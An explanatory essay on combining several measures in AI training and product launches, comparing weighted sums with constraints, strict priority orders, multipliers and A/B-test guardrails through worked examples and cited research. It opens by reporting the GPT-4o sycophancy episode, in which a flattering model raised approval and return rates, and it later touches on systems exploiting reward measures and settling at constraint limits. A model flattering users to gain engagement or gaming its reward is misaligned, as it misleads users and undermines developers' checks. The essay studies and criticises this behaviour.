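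The launch error was arguably more serious. Developers can't foresee every effect of a change in rewards, so they need a check that still works when the weights are wrong. OpenAI's testers provided that check, but managers set the testers' judgement aside because it conflicted with the numbers.

Giving the testers more weight would have helped, but only up to a point. Suppose managers score each new version against the old one and launch it if the total is above zero.

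| Version | Approval | Return | Testers' judgement | Total with equal weights | Total with double weight on testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| More flattering | +4 | +2 | −2.5 | +3.5 | +1 |

Doubling the weight on the testers' concern blocks the first version but not the second, which is more harmful. More flattery worries the testers more, but it also raises users' approval and return rate, so a more harmful model can also have larger gains to offset the testers' warning.

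### From a weight to a condition for launch

OpenAI announced remedies for both errors. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change in the weights may help if people tire of flattery, but someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot could keep reporting satisfaction for months.

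In its May post, OpenAI said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and consider an early trial for volunteers.

The promise to block launches is a *constraint*, a minimum standard that a model must meet before its other results count. If the standard were a testers' score of at least −1, both versions in the example above would fail, however much users liked them. With such a standard, the managers no longer have to decide how many extra daily users would make up for a given amount of flattery.

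Developers still have to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI gave no threshold, and its announcement also described "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", so good numbers could still influence the decision. A constraint also can't prevent problems it doesn't cover. OpenAI could already block a model that failed its safety evaluations, but those tests were mostly about malicious users, and HH passed. Under the new rule, developers still had to combine several rewards in training and choose their weights.

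Later models were less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o. It also cites research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results suggest that OpenAI's changes worked, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from the launch rule and how much from better training.

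The improvement was unpopular with many users, who found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. According to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, officials said in internal meetings that the company did so partly because they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

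In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It added that less time in the app is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". A spokeswoman gave the Times the same defence and described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

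This argument has some merit. A person who gets a correct answer in one minute and comes back the next day with another question is probably benefiting, but a measure of time spent would undervalue such short visits. People can also switch to a competing chatbot fairly easily if ChatGPT stops being useful.

HH is the best evidence against choosing between versions by how often people return. More people came back to it daily, but OpenAI still judged it bad enough to withdraw. A version can gain visits through flattery while remaining just as good at everything else. Heavier use also went with more loneliness and dependence in the month-long ChatGPT study described earlier, which is another reason for caution.

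OpenAI continued to care whether users returned. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It was close to that number seven months later, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

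In December 2025 Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals. One person who worked on GPT-4o said that this training had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

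These reports describe users' return as a company goal and as a result that staff check when they test new versions. None describes it as a reward in training, but it can still influence the model. If staff try many versions and prefer those that people come back to, they select for whatever brings people back, as they did with HH.

OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It made the promise in January, shortly before it began testing advertisements. The promise doesn't cover the number of daily users, so OpenAI could keep it while pursuing the October goal. For example, a person who checks in for reassurance every morning counts as a daily user but adds very little time.

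Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the advertisements (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she argued in an essay that the company already optimised for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. She attributed the claim to press reports, so it adds little independent evidence.

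More evidence may come from legal proceedings. In June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October eight states sued the company separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. The HH episode only partly supports that claim. Managers released a flattering model after seeing that people returned to it more often, but this doesn't show that they intended to create dependence, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days.

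## How constraints and priority orders replace weights

OpenAI's promise to block a badly behaved model however much users like it needs no exchange rate between measures. Several other rules also avoid one. Suppose a video app must choose between three feeds:

| | Videos viewers call "worth my time" | Minutes watched a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed A | 62% | 30 |
| Feed B | 61% | 45 |
| Feed C | 52% | 60 |

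A weighted sum that counts a percentage point and a minute equally picks C, with a score of 112.

### Floors, strict orders and thresholds

The app could use a constraint like OpenAI's, with a floor on the survey share. If $m_1$ is that share, $m_2$ is minutes and $c$ is the floor, the rule is

$$\max_x\; m_2(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_1(x) \ge c$$

With a floor of 60%, the app picks B. Feed C fails, and A gets no credit for its extra percentage point.

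A *lexicographic order* ranks the measures strictly, so a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. Dictionaries order words in this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Feed $x$ beats feed $y$ if

$$m_1(x) > m_1(y), \quad\text{or}\quad m_1(x) = m_1(y)\ \text{and}\ m_2(x) > m_2(y)$$

With the survey ranked first, the app picks A. Feed B's 15 extra minutes can't make up for a single percentage point.

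A *lexicographic order with thresholds* ignores any improvement in $m_1$ above a threshold $\tau$. It compares the options' values of $\min(m_1, \tau)$ first, and compares minutes only if those values are equal. With a threshold of 60%, A and B both count as 60%, so B wins on minutes.

A constraint and a thresholded order select the same feed as long as at least one feed reaches the floor. If the company raises the floor to 65%, the constraint rules out every feed, but the thresholded order still selects A, which comes closest. With several thresholds, the order also determines which one to give up first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the order among thresholds makes no difference when one option can meet them all.

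Unlike a fixed threshold, a *slack* limits how far a measure may fall below the best available value. If the best feed scores 62%, a slack of five percentage points accepts every feed that scores at least 57%. If the app develops a feed that scores 70%, the cut-off rises to 65% and excludes feed B, which a fixed threshold of 60% would still accept.

### Why no single score can express a strict order

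In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu worked out the conditions under which an order of preference can be represented by giving each option a single number. In a review of *Decision Processes*, the book containing Debreu's chapter, Suppes (1955) gives the lexicographic order of points on a plane as an example that no numerical function can represent.

To see why, suppose a score $U(x, y)$ did represent the priority order, where $x$ is the survey share and $y$ is minutes, and both can take any value in a range. For any share $x$, one minute beats none, so there is a gap between $U(x,0)$ and the larger number $U(x,1)$. A higher share wins whatever the minutes, so its gap lies entirely above the gap for $x$. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each possible share would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be listed in a numbered sequence, and the values in a continuous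 range can't, so there aren't enough fractions and the score can't exist.

When there are finitely many options, a large enough weight on $m_1$ can reproduce the priority order. The weight must exceed the largest difference in $m_2$ divided by the smallest difference in $m_1$. In the table, those differences are 30 minutes and one percentage point, so a weight of 31 minutes per point ranks the feeds A, B, C. If a feed with 61.9% and 62 minutes is added, it scores 1,980.9 at that weight, which beats A's 1,952 and breaks the order. The weight then has to exceed 320 minutes per point.

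Computers store measures to a limited number of digits, so a large enough weight always exists in principle. But if the survey predictions have six decimal places, ties will be so rare that minutes almost never matter.

Debreu's result doesn't apply to a single floor. The app could give every feed that meets the floor 2,000 points, more than the minutes in a day, then rank feeds by points plus minutes. This score jumps at the floor, so it isn't a weighted sum of the two measures.

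### A weight that adjusts itself

At the best solution, a constraint often acts like a weight. Suppose the app can vary its survey share $q$ continuously, and the most viewing it can get at each share is $m = 100 - q^2/100$ minutes. To maximise viewing with a floor of $c$, an analyst adds the constraint to the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L = 100 - \frac{q^2}{100} + \lambda\,(q - c)$$

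At the maximum, the derivative $-q/50 + \lambda$ is zero, so $\lambda = q/50$. With a floor of 50%, the multiplier is 1 and the app gets 75 minutes. Maximizing a weighted sum in which one percentage point counts as much as one minute would give the same feed. The multiplier is also the rate at which viewing time falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor from 50% to 51% reduces viewing by about one minute. If the most-watched feed already exceeded the floor, the multiplier would be zero and the survey would not affect the choice of feed.

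Now suppose publishers learn to make clickbait that holds people longer, and the trade-off becomes $m = 120 - q^2/50$.

| Rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weight of 1 on the survey | 50%, 75 minutes | 25%, 107.5 minutes |
| Floor of 50% | 50%, 75 minutes (multiplier 1) | 50%, 70 minutes (multiplier 2) |

The share of worthwhile videos halves with the fixed weight but stays the same with the floor, because the multiplier doubles, however much that reduces viewing.

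A program can find the new multiplier without knowing the formula for the trade-off. It repeatedly picks the best feed for the current multiplier, measures the shortfall and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - q)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.02$, the multiplier goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2, while the survey share rises from 25% to 37.5%, 43.75% and so on.

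Developers of chat assistants use multipliers in training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method in which one model learns to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training maximises average helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from the starting version, while average harm stays under a ceiling. Fixed weights and multipliers can also work together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) scores a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

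$$S(x,y) = \sum_k w_k R_k(x,y) + \sum_j \lambda_j R_j(x,y)$$

The developers fix the weights $w_k$ on ordinary rewards, and training adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_j$ on rewards that must reach a minimum.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and doing so implicitly sets an exchange rate between the measures. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) used a multiplier that rose while the model's harm score was over the limit and fell once it was under. Looser limits made the model more helpful but also more harmful, and the researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between the two.

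Multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts a method that prevents over-optimisation by raising each reward only as far as a target. The original method passed the multipliers through a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1, but they stayed high for too long after the model had met its targets. The adapted version clips them to that range instead.

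*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids updating a multiplier by subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of harm above the limit. The video app could similarly maximise

$$m - p\,\max(0,\ 50 - q)$$

After the change in clickbait, any penalty $p$ of 2 or more gives a survey share of exactly 50%, whereas an ordinary weight of 3 on every percentage point would push the share to 75% and viewing down to 7.5 minutes. Setting the penalty too high is therefore safe, at least in this example, but a penalty of 1 would let the share fall to 25%. The designer needs to know roughly how high the multiplier could go.

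### Options that no weights select

Sometimes no multiplier or weight gives the same answer as the constraint. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two measures. With a weight of $w$ on the first measure and $1-w$ on the second, their totals are

$$10w, \qquad 4, \qquad 10(1-w)$$

If three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two measures with weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted scores are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so (4, 4) never wins. But a company that requires at least 3 on each measure must choose (4, 4), because each of the other policies scores 0 on one measure.

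The policy (4, 4) is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both measures. But it lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5), so no weighted sum will select it. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "supported" for the part of the front that weighted sums can find. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) quotes textbooks that call this limitation the major drawback of weighted sums.

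A self-adjusting multiplier doesn't help here. Suppose a program maximises the first measure with a floor of 3 on the second. If the multiplier is below 1, the program picks (10, 0), which misses the floor, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier is above 1, the program picks (0, 10), which exceeds the floor, so the multiplier falls. The program keeps switching between these two options and never settles on (4, 4).

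*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if a system picks one of two policies at random at the start and keeps to it, its expected score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of picking each. If two policies score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two measures, an even mix averages (5, 5), which beats a policy that scores (4, 4). To maximise the first measure with a floor of 3 on the second, the system would pick (10, 0) with a 70% chance and (0, 10) otherwise, averaging (7, 3). According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), when random choices are allowed, mixing the policies that weighted sums find is enough to build a best policy for any preference that rises with every measure.

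That result concerns average scores, which may not be what matters to users. If a company draws a policy once for each user, 70% of them get nothing on the second measure, although the average meets the floor. If it draws again every day, each user gets some of both over a week. Similarly, a ceiling on a chat assistant's average harm permits a few very harmful replies among many harmless ones. A company therefore has to decide whether a floor applies to the average, to each user or to each reply. If every user must get at least 3 on both measures every day, (4, 4) is again the only choice.

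The same problem affects attempts to spare people from stating weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that people find it easier to choose between actual options than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, so a program could compute a set of good policies and let people pick. But if the program keeps only policies that are best for some set of weights, it won't offer them (4, 4).

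### Training a system to follow a strict order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two ways to train a system on a strict order. In one, the program learns a separate prediction $Q_i(s,a)$ for each measure: the total it can expect in future if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. To choose an action, it follows these steps:

1. With a small probability, pick an action at random, so that the program keeps learning about all of them.
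2. Otherwise, find the best prediction on the most important measure and discard every action more than a tolerance $\tau$ below it.
3. Repeat with the next measure, considering only the actions that remain.
4. After the last measure, pick at random from what is left.

Suppose three videos have predicted survey scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60 and predicted minutes of 5, 9 and 20. With a tolerance of 0.02, the first two videos remain, and the second wins because it has more predicted minutes. With a tolerance of 0.005, only the first remains. With a tolerance of 0.3, all three remain and the third wins.

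After each action, the program observes the reward $R_i$ and the new situation $s'$, and updates its predictions:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor, and $\Delta_i$ is the set of actions that remain after filtering by all the more important measures. Restricting the maximum to $\Delta_i$ keeps the program's predictions from including minutes it could get only by sacrificing the survey measure later.

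Skalse and colleagues prove that this method reaches the right policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the program tries each action in each situation infinitely often, and a few technical conditions hold. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions, which is usually unknown beforehand. For any tolerance $\tau$, the eventual loss on the most important measure is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit is 0.4, or 20 times the tolerance, because the program can give up a little at every step.

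The other method suits large neural networks. It first maximises the most important measure, reaching a level $k_1$, then maximises the next measure while keeping the first above $k_1 - \tau$, and so on. Multipliers enforce these floors. In practice, the program trains on all the measures at once but learns the more important ones faster, so it ends up as if it had finished each in turn. At each step it is training on a weighted sum of the measures, with weights that change as training proceeds.

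A company using a strict order can ask for a system that is as safe as possible without knowing what level of safety is achievable, whereas with a constraint, it has to set a number. Neither method guarantees safe behaviour during training, so a company would have to be careful about training on live users.

### Faults in methods that use thresholds

Programs that follow thresholded orders commonly use a similar method, *thresholded Q-learning*, which keeps every action whose prediction reaches the threshold. Tercan and Prabhu show that it can fail in a very small maze where the main goal is to reach the exit and the secondary goal is to avoid penalty tiles on the way.

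Suppose the exit is worth 10 points, each step of delay reduces its predicted value by 10%, and the threshold is 10. Only the final move into the exit reaches the threshold. The move before it is worth 9, and the one before that 8.1. Since every earlier move falls short, the program considers only the main goal and takes the quickest route, straight across the penalty tiles. Without the discount, every move is worth 10 and meets the threshold, because the program could still reach the exit afterwards. Delay no longer lowers a move's value, so the program may avoid the penalty tiles by never leaving the maze.

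A chat assistant could have the same difficulty if its main measure were whether it solved the user's problem by the end of a conversation and its secondary measure applied to the replies along the way.

Earlier researchers had found another fault, which appears when the main measure builds up gradually. Suppose each session should include at least three worthwhile videos. After two, one more would be enough, but the predictions cover only videos still to come, so the program keeps searching for three more. Both faults arise because Q-learning splits a total into the next reward and the best total after it, and a total with a threshold doesn't split that way.

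Tercan and Prabhu propose changing the model's parameters directly. At each update, their program finds the most important measure still below its threshold and calculates the parameter change that would raise it fastest. If that change might lower a more important measure, the program tilts it towards raising that measure too, with an adjustable safety margin. If no direction protects all the more important measures, training stops. The method only partly fixes the faults. On two mazes designed to expose them, it found a policy with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other.

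### Kuaishou's two-stage method

Kuaishou wanted to maximise watch time without sacrificing shares, downloads and comments. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, state the problem with a floor on each secondary measure:

$$\max_\pi\; E[V_1^\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[V_i^\pi] \ge C_i, \quad i = 2, \dots, m$$

$V_1^\pi$ is the future watch time under policy $\pi$, and the other $V_i^\pi$ are the totals for the secondary measures. Combining the measures with ordinary multipliers worked poorly. The app records watch time for every video, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing or commenting on any, so watch time dominated the sum. Searching for several multipliers at once also took too long, because each attempt required training a new policy.

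The engineers therefore trained in two stages. First, they trained a separate policy for each secondary measure, ignoring watch time. (The live system used one policy for shares, downloads and comments together.) Then they trained the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage. With one secondary policy $\pi_2$, the main policy moves towards

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_2(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_1(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

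where $A_1$ is how much more watch time than usual the app expects from showing video $a$.

Suppose the secondary policy shows a funny clip 80% of the time and a long film 20% of the time, and the film's advantage in watch time is 1 while the clip's is 0. With $\lambda = 5$, the main policy shows the clip 77% of the time. This falls to 60% with $\lambda = 1$ and 35% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

The floors $C_i$ don't appear in this formula. The engineers set $\lambda$ by hand and used the same value for every secondary measure, so it works as a fixed weight on similarity. In an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), a competing method also had a fixed multiplier because the researchers found it hard in practice to specify the level that the constraint should require.

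Staying close to a policy that earns many shares and comments doesn't guarantee a minimum number of either. In tests on past data, interactions fell when $\lambda$ was too small, as expected, but also when it was too large. Comments also fell slightly in the live test. The method protects secondary measures more than a plain sum does, but it doesn't enforce the constraint in the original problem.

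### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

Companies most often use constraints when deciding whether to launch a change. A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not harm by more than a set margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify, which recommends a launch only if a change meets all four of these conditions:

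| Type of metric | Example | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Minutes of music | At least one is significantly better |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts | For every one, the test rules out a loss as large as the margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash, plus all success and guardrail metrics | None is significantly worse |
| Quality | Whether the two groups have the expected sizes | No check finds a significant problem |

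The guardrail and deterioration conditions put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose the margin for podcast minutes is 1%. Leaving aside corrections for running several tests, three changes might come out like this:

| Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval | Guardrail condition | Deterioration condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1% | −1.3% to +1.5% | Fails | Passes |
| −0.1% | −0.6% to +0.4% | Passes | Passes |
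| −0.5% | −0.8% to −0.2% | Passes | Fails |

The change with the best estimate fails because its test was too small to rule out a serious loss. A company that checked only for statistically significant harm would have launched it, and could pass almost any change by testing it on too few people. The last change causes a small but clear loss. The loss is within the margin, but Spotify's rule still blocks the change.

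A company could instead combine its metrics in a weighted sum, which experimenters call an *overall evaluation criterion*. Schultzberg and colleagues object that this takes long research and strong agreement within the company, and that staff may struggle to understand a complicated score. Guardrails need less agreement, because nobody has to decide how many minutes of music make up for a lost minute of podcasts. But under the guardrail rule, the size of a gain doesn't count, so a tiny gain in music can justify a launch if it is statistically significant, and an enormous one can't make up for a failed guardrail.

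Each extra guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. To restore an overall chance of 80% with ten guardrails and a success metric, Schultzberg and colleagues' correction requires each test to have about a 98.2% chance of passing. At the usual 5% significance level, each test then needs roughly 2.3 times as many users as one designed for an 80% chance.

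## When constraints do better than a weighted sum, and when they do worse

Every guardrail blocks some good changes, so a company needs a reason to prefer one to a weight.

### Conditions that favour a constraint

People who disagree about the exchange rate between two measures can often still agree on a limit for one of them. Suppose three managers at a chatbot company say how many extra solved tasks would make up for one conversation that leaves a user badly distressed, and they answer 10, 200 and 5,000. Any single weight would contradict at least two of their answers. All three might still accept a rule that a new version may not cause more distress than the current one. The rule implies an exchange rate, given by the Lagrange multiplier, but nobody has to agree on it beforehand.

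A single weight also works badly when harm rises steeply past some point. Suppose each daily chat with an assistant is worth 1 to a user, and chats beyond the fifth do harm equal to the square of the excess. With $x$ chats a day, the user's benefit is

$$x - \max(0,\ x-5)^2$$

A fixed penalty per chat pushes the number of chats up without limit if it is below 1 and down to zero if it is above 1. A ceiling of 5 chats gives a benefit of 5, and ceilings of 4 and 6 give benefits of 4 and 5, so a slightly wrong ceiling reduces the benefit only a little. The highest possible benefit is 5.25, at 5.5 chats. A company that knew how the harm grows with the number of chats could subtract it directly and get that benefit, so a ceiling is most useful when the company knows only roughly where the harm begins.

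Some measures are reliable over only part of their range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compared a small reward model with a larger one that stood in for human judges. The small model picked the right reply in 76% of pairs when the replies resembled its training data, but in only 58% when they didn't. A ceiling on the reward is a crude way to stop training before it depends on unfamiliar replies.

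A system can make up for losses on a vital measure with gains on an easy one. Lowering the weight on answer length didn't reliably prevent this in *GDPO*, which then tried giving the length reward only to correct answers. Accuracy on hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. On four other sets of problems, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The condition also made the weight on length more useful, because lowering it now had a steady effect.

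### Constrained training of language models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers scored the results by averaging other automatic measures of word choice and variety. Maximising either reward alone first raised this score and then lowered it.

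They therefore tried to hold each reward at the level where the evaluation score peaked. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two peaks found separately, and training towards that pair worked better than training towards the separate peaks.

The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting version while multipliers held both rewards at their targets. It ended with a higher evaluation score than training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used 10 trial runs to choose the weights and the same number to find the targets. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. A method that maximised the weighted sum with a ceiling on each reward did worse than the other constrained methods, probably because training was unstable.

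This is fairly good evidence for constraints, but it comes from one dataset with two rewards and no human judges. The researchers also needed repeated access to the evaluation score to find the targets. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* tried the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, the constraint held the training reward near its target, but the score from the larger reward model kept changing, since replies can get better or worse while earning the same reward. That paper proposes a rival method, which did better in its experiments.

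*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a self-adjusting multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either harmlessness or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided this but still did worse than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier might select the same model, but Moskovitz and colleagues note that training with that weight from the start isn't guaranteed to produce it.

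*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in a driving simulator. A driving plan scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or runs a red light. Otherwise its score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The constrained method required plans to avoid each of the first three violations at least 99% of the time.

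| Training | Driving score | Plans that stay in the drivable area | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Tuned weights | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| The driving score itself as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Multipliers with 99% floors | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often. Using the driving score as the reward also worked poorly. Girgis and colleagues explain that any serious violation reduced the reward to zero, so the model got no credit for improving in other ways. A strict pass-or-fail rule can therefore work for judging a finished system but not for training it.

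They also trained models on school mathematics, with floors on correctness and format and a reward for short answers. With these constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of problems right, compared with 76.8% for *GDPO*'s weighted method, but its answers were twice as long. When the researchers combined the rewards before normalising them instead of afterwards, the constrained model's accuracy fell to 73.1%, a larger difference than the one between the constrained and weighted methods.

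### Kuaishou's live results

In their 2022 work on short videos, Cai and colleagues tested four methods on Kuaishou users for one day. Each method served 5% of users, and the other 80% got the app's usual ranking, which is the baseline for these changes:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
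| Separate predictions, combined with a fixed weight | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The two-stage method beat the combined reward on every measure. The difference in watch time is small and could be chance, since the test lasted a day and the results have no margins of error, but the difference in shares is much larger. The method doesn't enforce a minimum on any measure, so the result is better evidence for learning rare measures separately than for using constraints. Comments fell under all four methods, so none would have passed if Kuaishou had required comments not to fall.

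The method also implies an exchange rate. Compared with the interactions-only policy, it gave up 1.68 percentage points of shares for 0.22 points of watch time, or almost 8 points of shares for each point of watch time.

### Noise under a strict order

Suppose option A is truly better than option B by 0.1 on the most important measure, and the measured difference has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1. If the errors are normal, A comes out ahead with probability

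$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{1}\right) = 0.54$$

A strict order would pick A only slightly more often than a coin toss would. To pick A 95% of the time, the company would need about 270 times as many users in the test. A strict order would also ignore every other measure, even if B solved twice as many users' problems, because exact ties on the first measure almost never happen.

A weighted sum can discount the noisy measure. If true differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of a true difference is about 1% of the measured difference, since 0.01/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.01. A measured lead of 2 then adds only 0.02 to the score before weighting, and the other measures can easily outweigh it.

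A strict order needs a tolerance instead. If the company treats measured differences below 2 as ties, the next measure decides between A and B about 95% of the time. But if A's true lead on the top measure were 1.5, that measure would settle the choice in A's favour only 31% of the time, and the rest of the time B could win with a tiny lead on the next measure. When the company sets the tolerance, it decides how much of one measure to risk for another, much as it does when it sets a weight.

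Small losses can also add up. If each new version is allowed to measure almost 2 worse than the last, the total loss could reach nearly 10 after five launches. The company can prevent this by comparing every version with the same baseline.

Floors have a similar problem with noise. Suppose at least 60% of users must call a version helpful, and the measured share has a standard error of 2 points. A version with a true share of 57% passes 7% of the time. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 75%. The company could require a measured share of at least 63.3% to guard against this, but a good version with a true share of 62% would then pass only 26% of the time.

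The same issue arises in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit on harm. The paper's method replaces the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

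### The win ratio in clinical trials

Medical trials often record deaths, hospital stays and symptoms. A common analysis counts only each patient's first serious event, so a short hospital stay can count as much as a death. In 2012 the statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the *win ratio*, which compares patients on the most serious outcome first.

The win ratio method compares every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. If one of the two died sooner, the other wins. If deaths don't settle the comparison, the method compares their hospital stays, though some pairs remain tied. The win ratio is the number of wins for the new treatment divided by the number of losses.

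Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, which makes 10,000 pairs:

| Decided by | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hospital stays | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,900 | 3,000 |

The win ratio is 1.3, which favours the new treatment, even though it did worse on deaths. Deaths are compared first within each pair, but the total counts a win on hospital stays as much as a win on deaths, so the strict order turns back into a sum with equal weights.

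Critics also object that the result depends on how long the trial lasts. Suppose a longer trial had the same ratios at each level, but deaths decided more pairs (2,700 wins and 3,000 losses) and hospital stays decided fewer (1,800 wins and 1,200 losses). The win ratio would fall to 1.07. The method also ignores the size of a difference, so living one day longer counts as much as living five years longer.

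A platform could compare users of two versions in the same way, first on distress and then on task success. It would need to report wins and losses at each level, because a total could hide a rise in distress.

### Settling at the limit and gaming it

When meeting a constraint lowers the main measure, an optimised system tends to end up right at the limit. Girgis and colleagues trained a program to cross a grid while limiting how often it stepped on lava or ran low on battery, with a limit of 1% for each. During training, the violation rates rose towards the limits. A company that allows 1% of conversations to go badly should therefore expect about 1% to do so. If its classifier misses a third of the bad conversations, the true rate will be about 1.5%.

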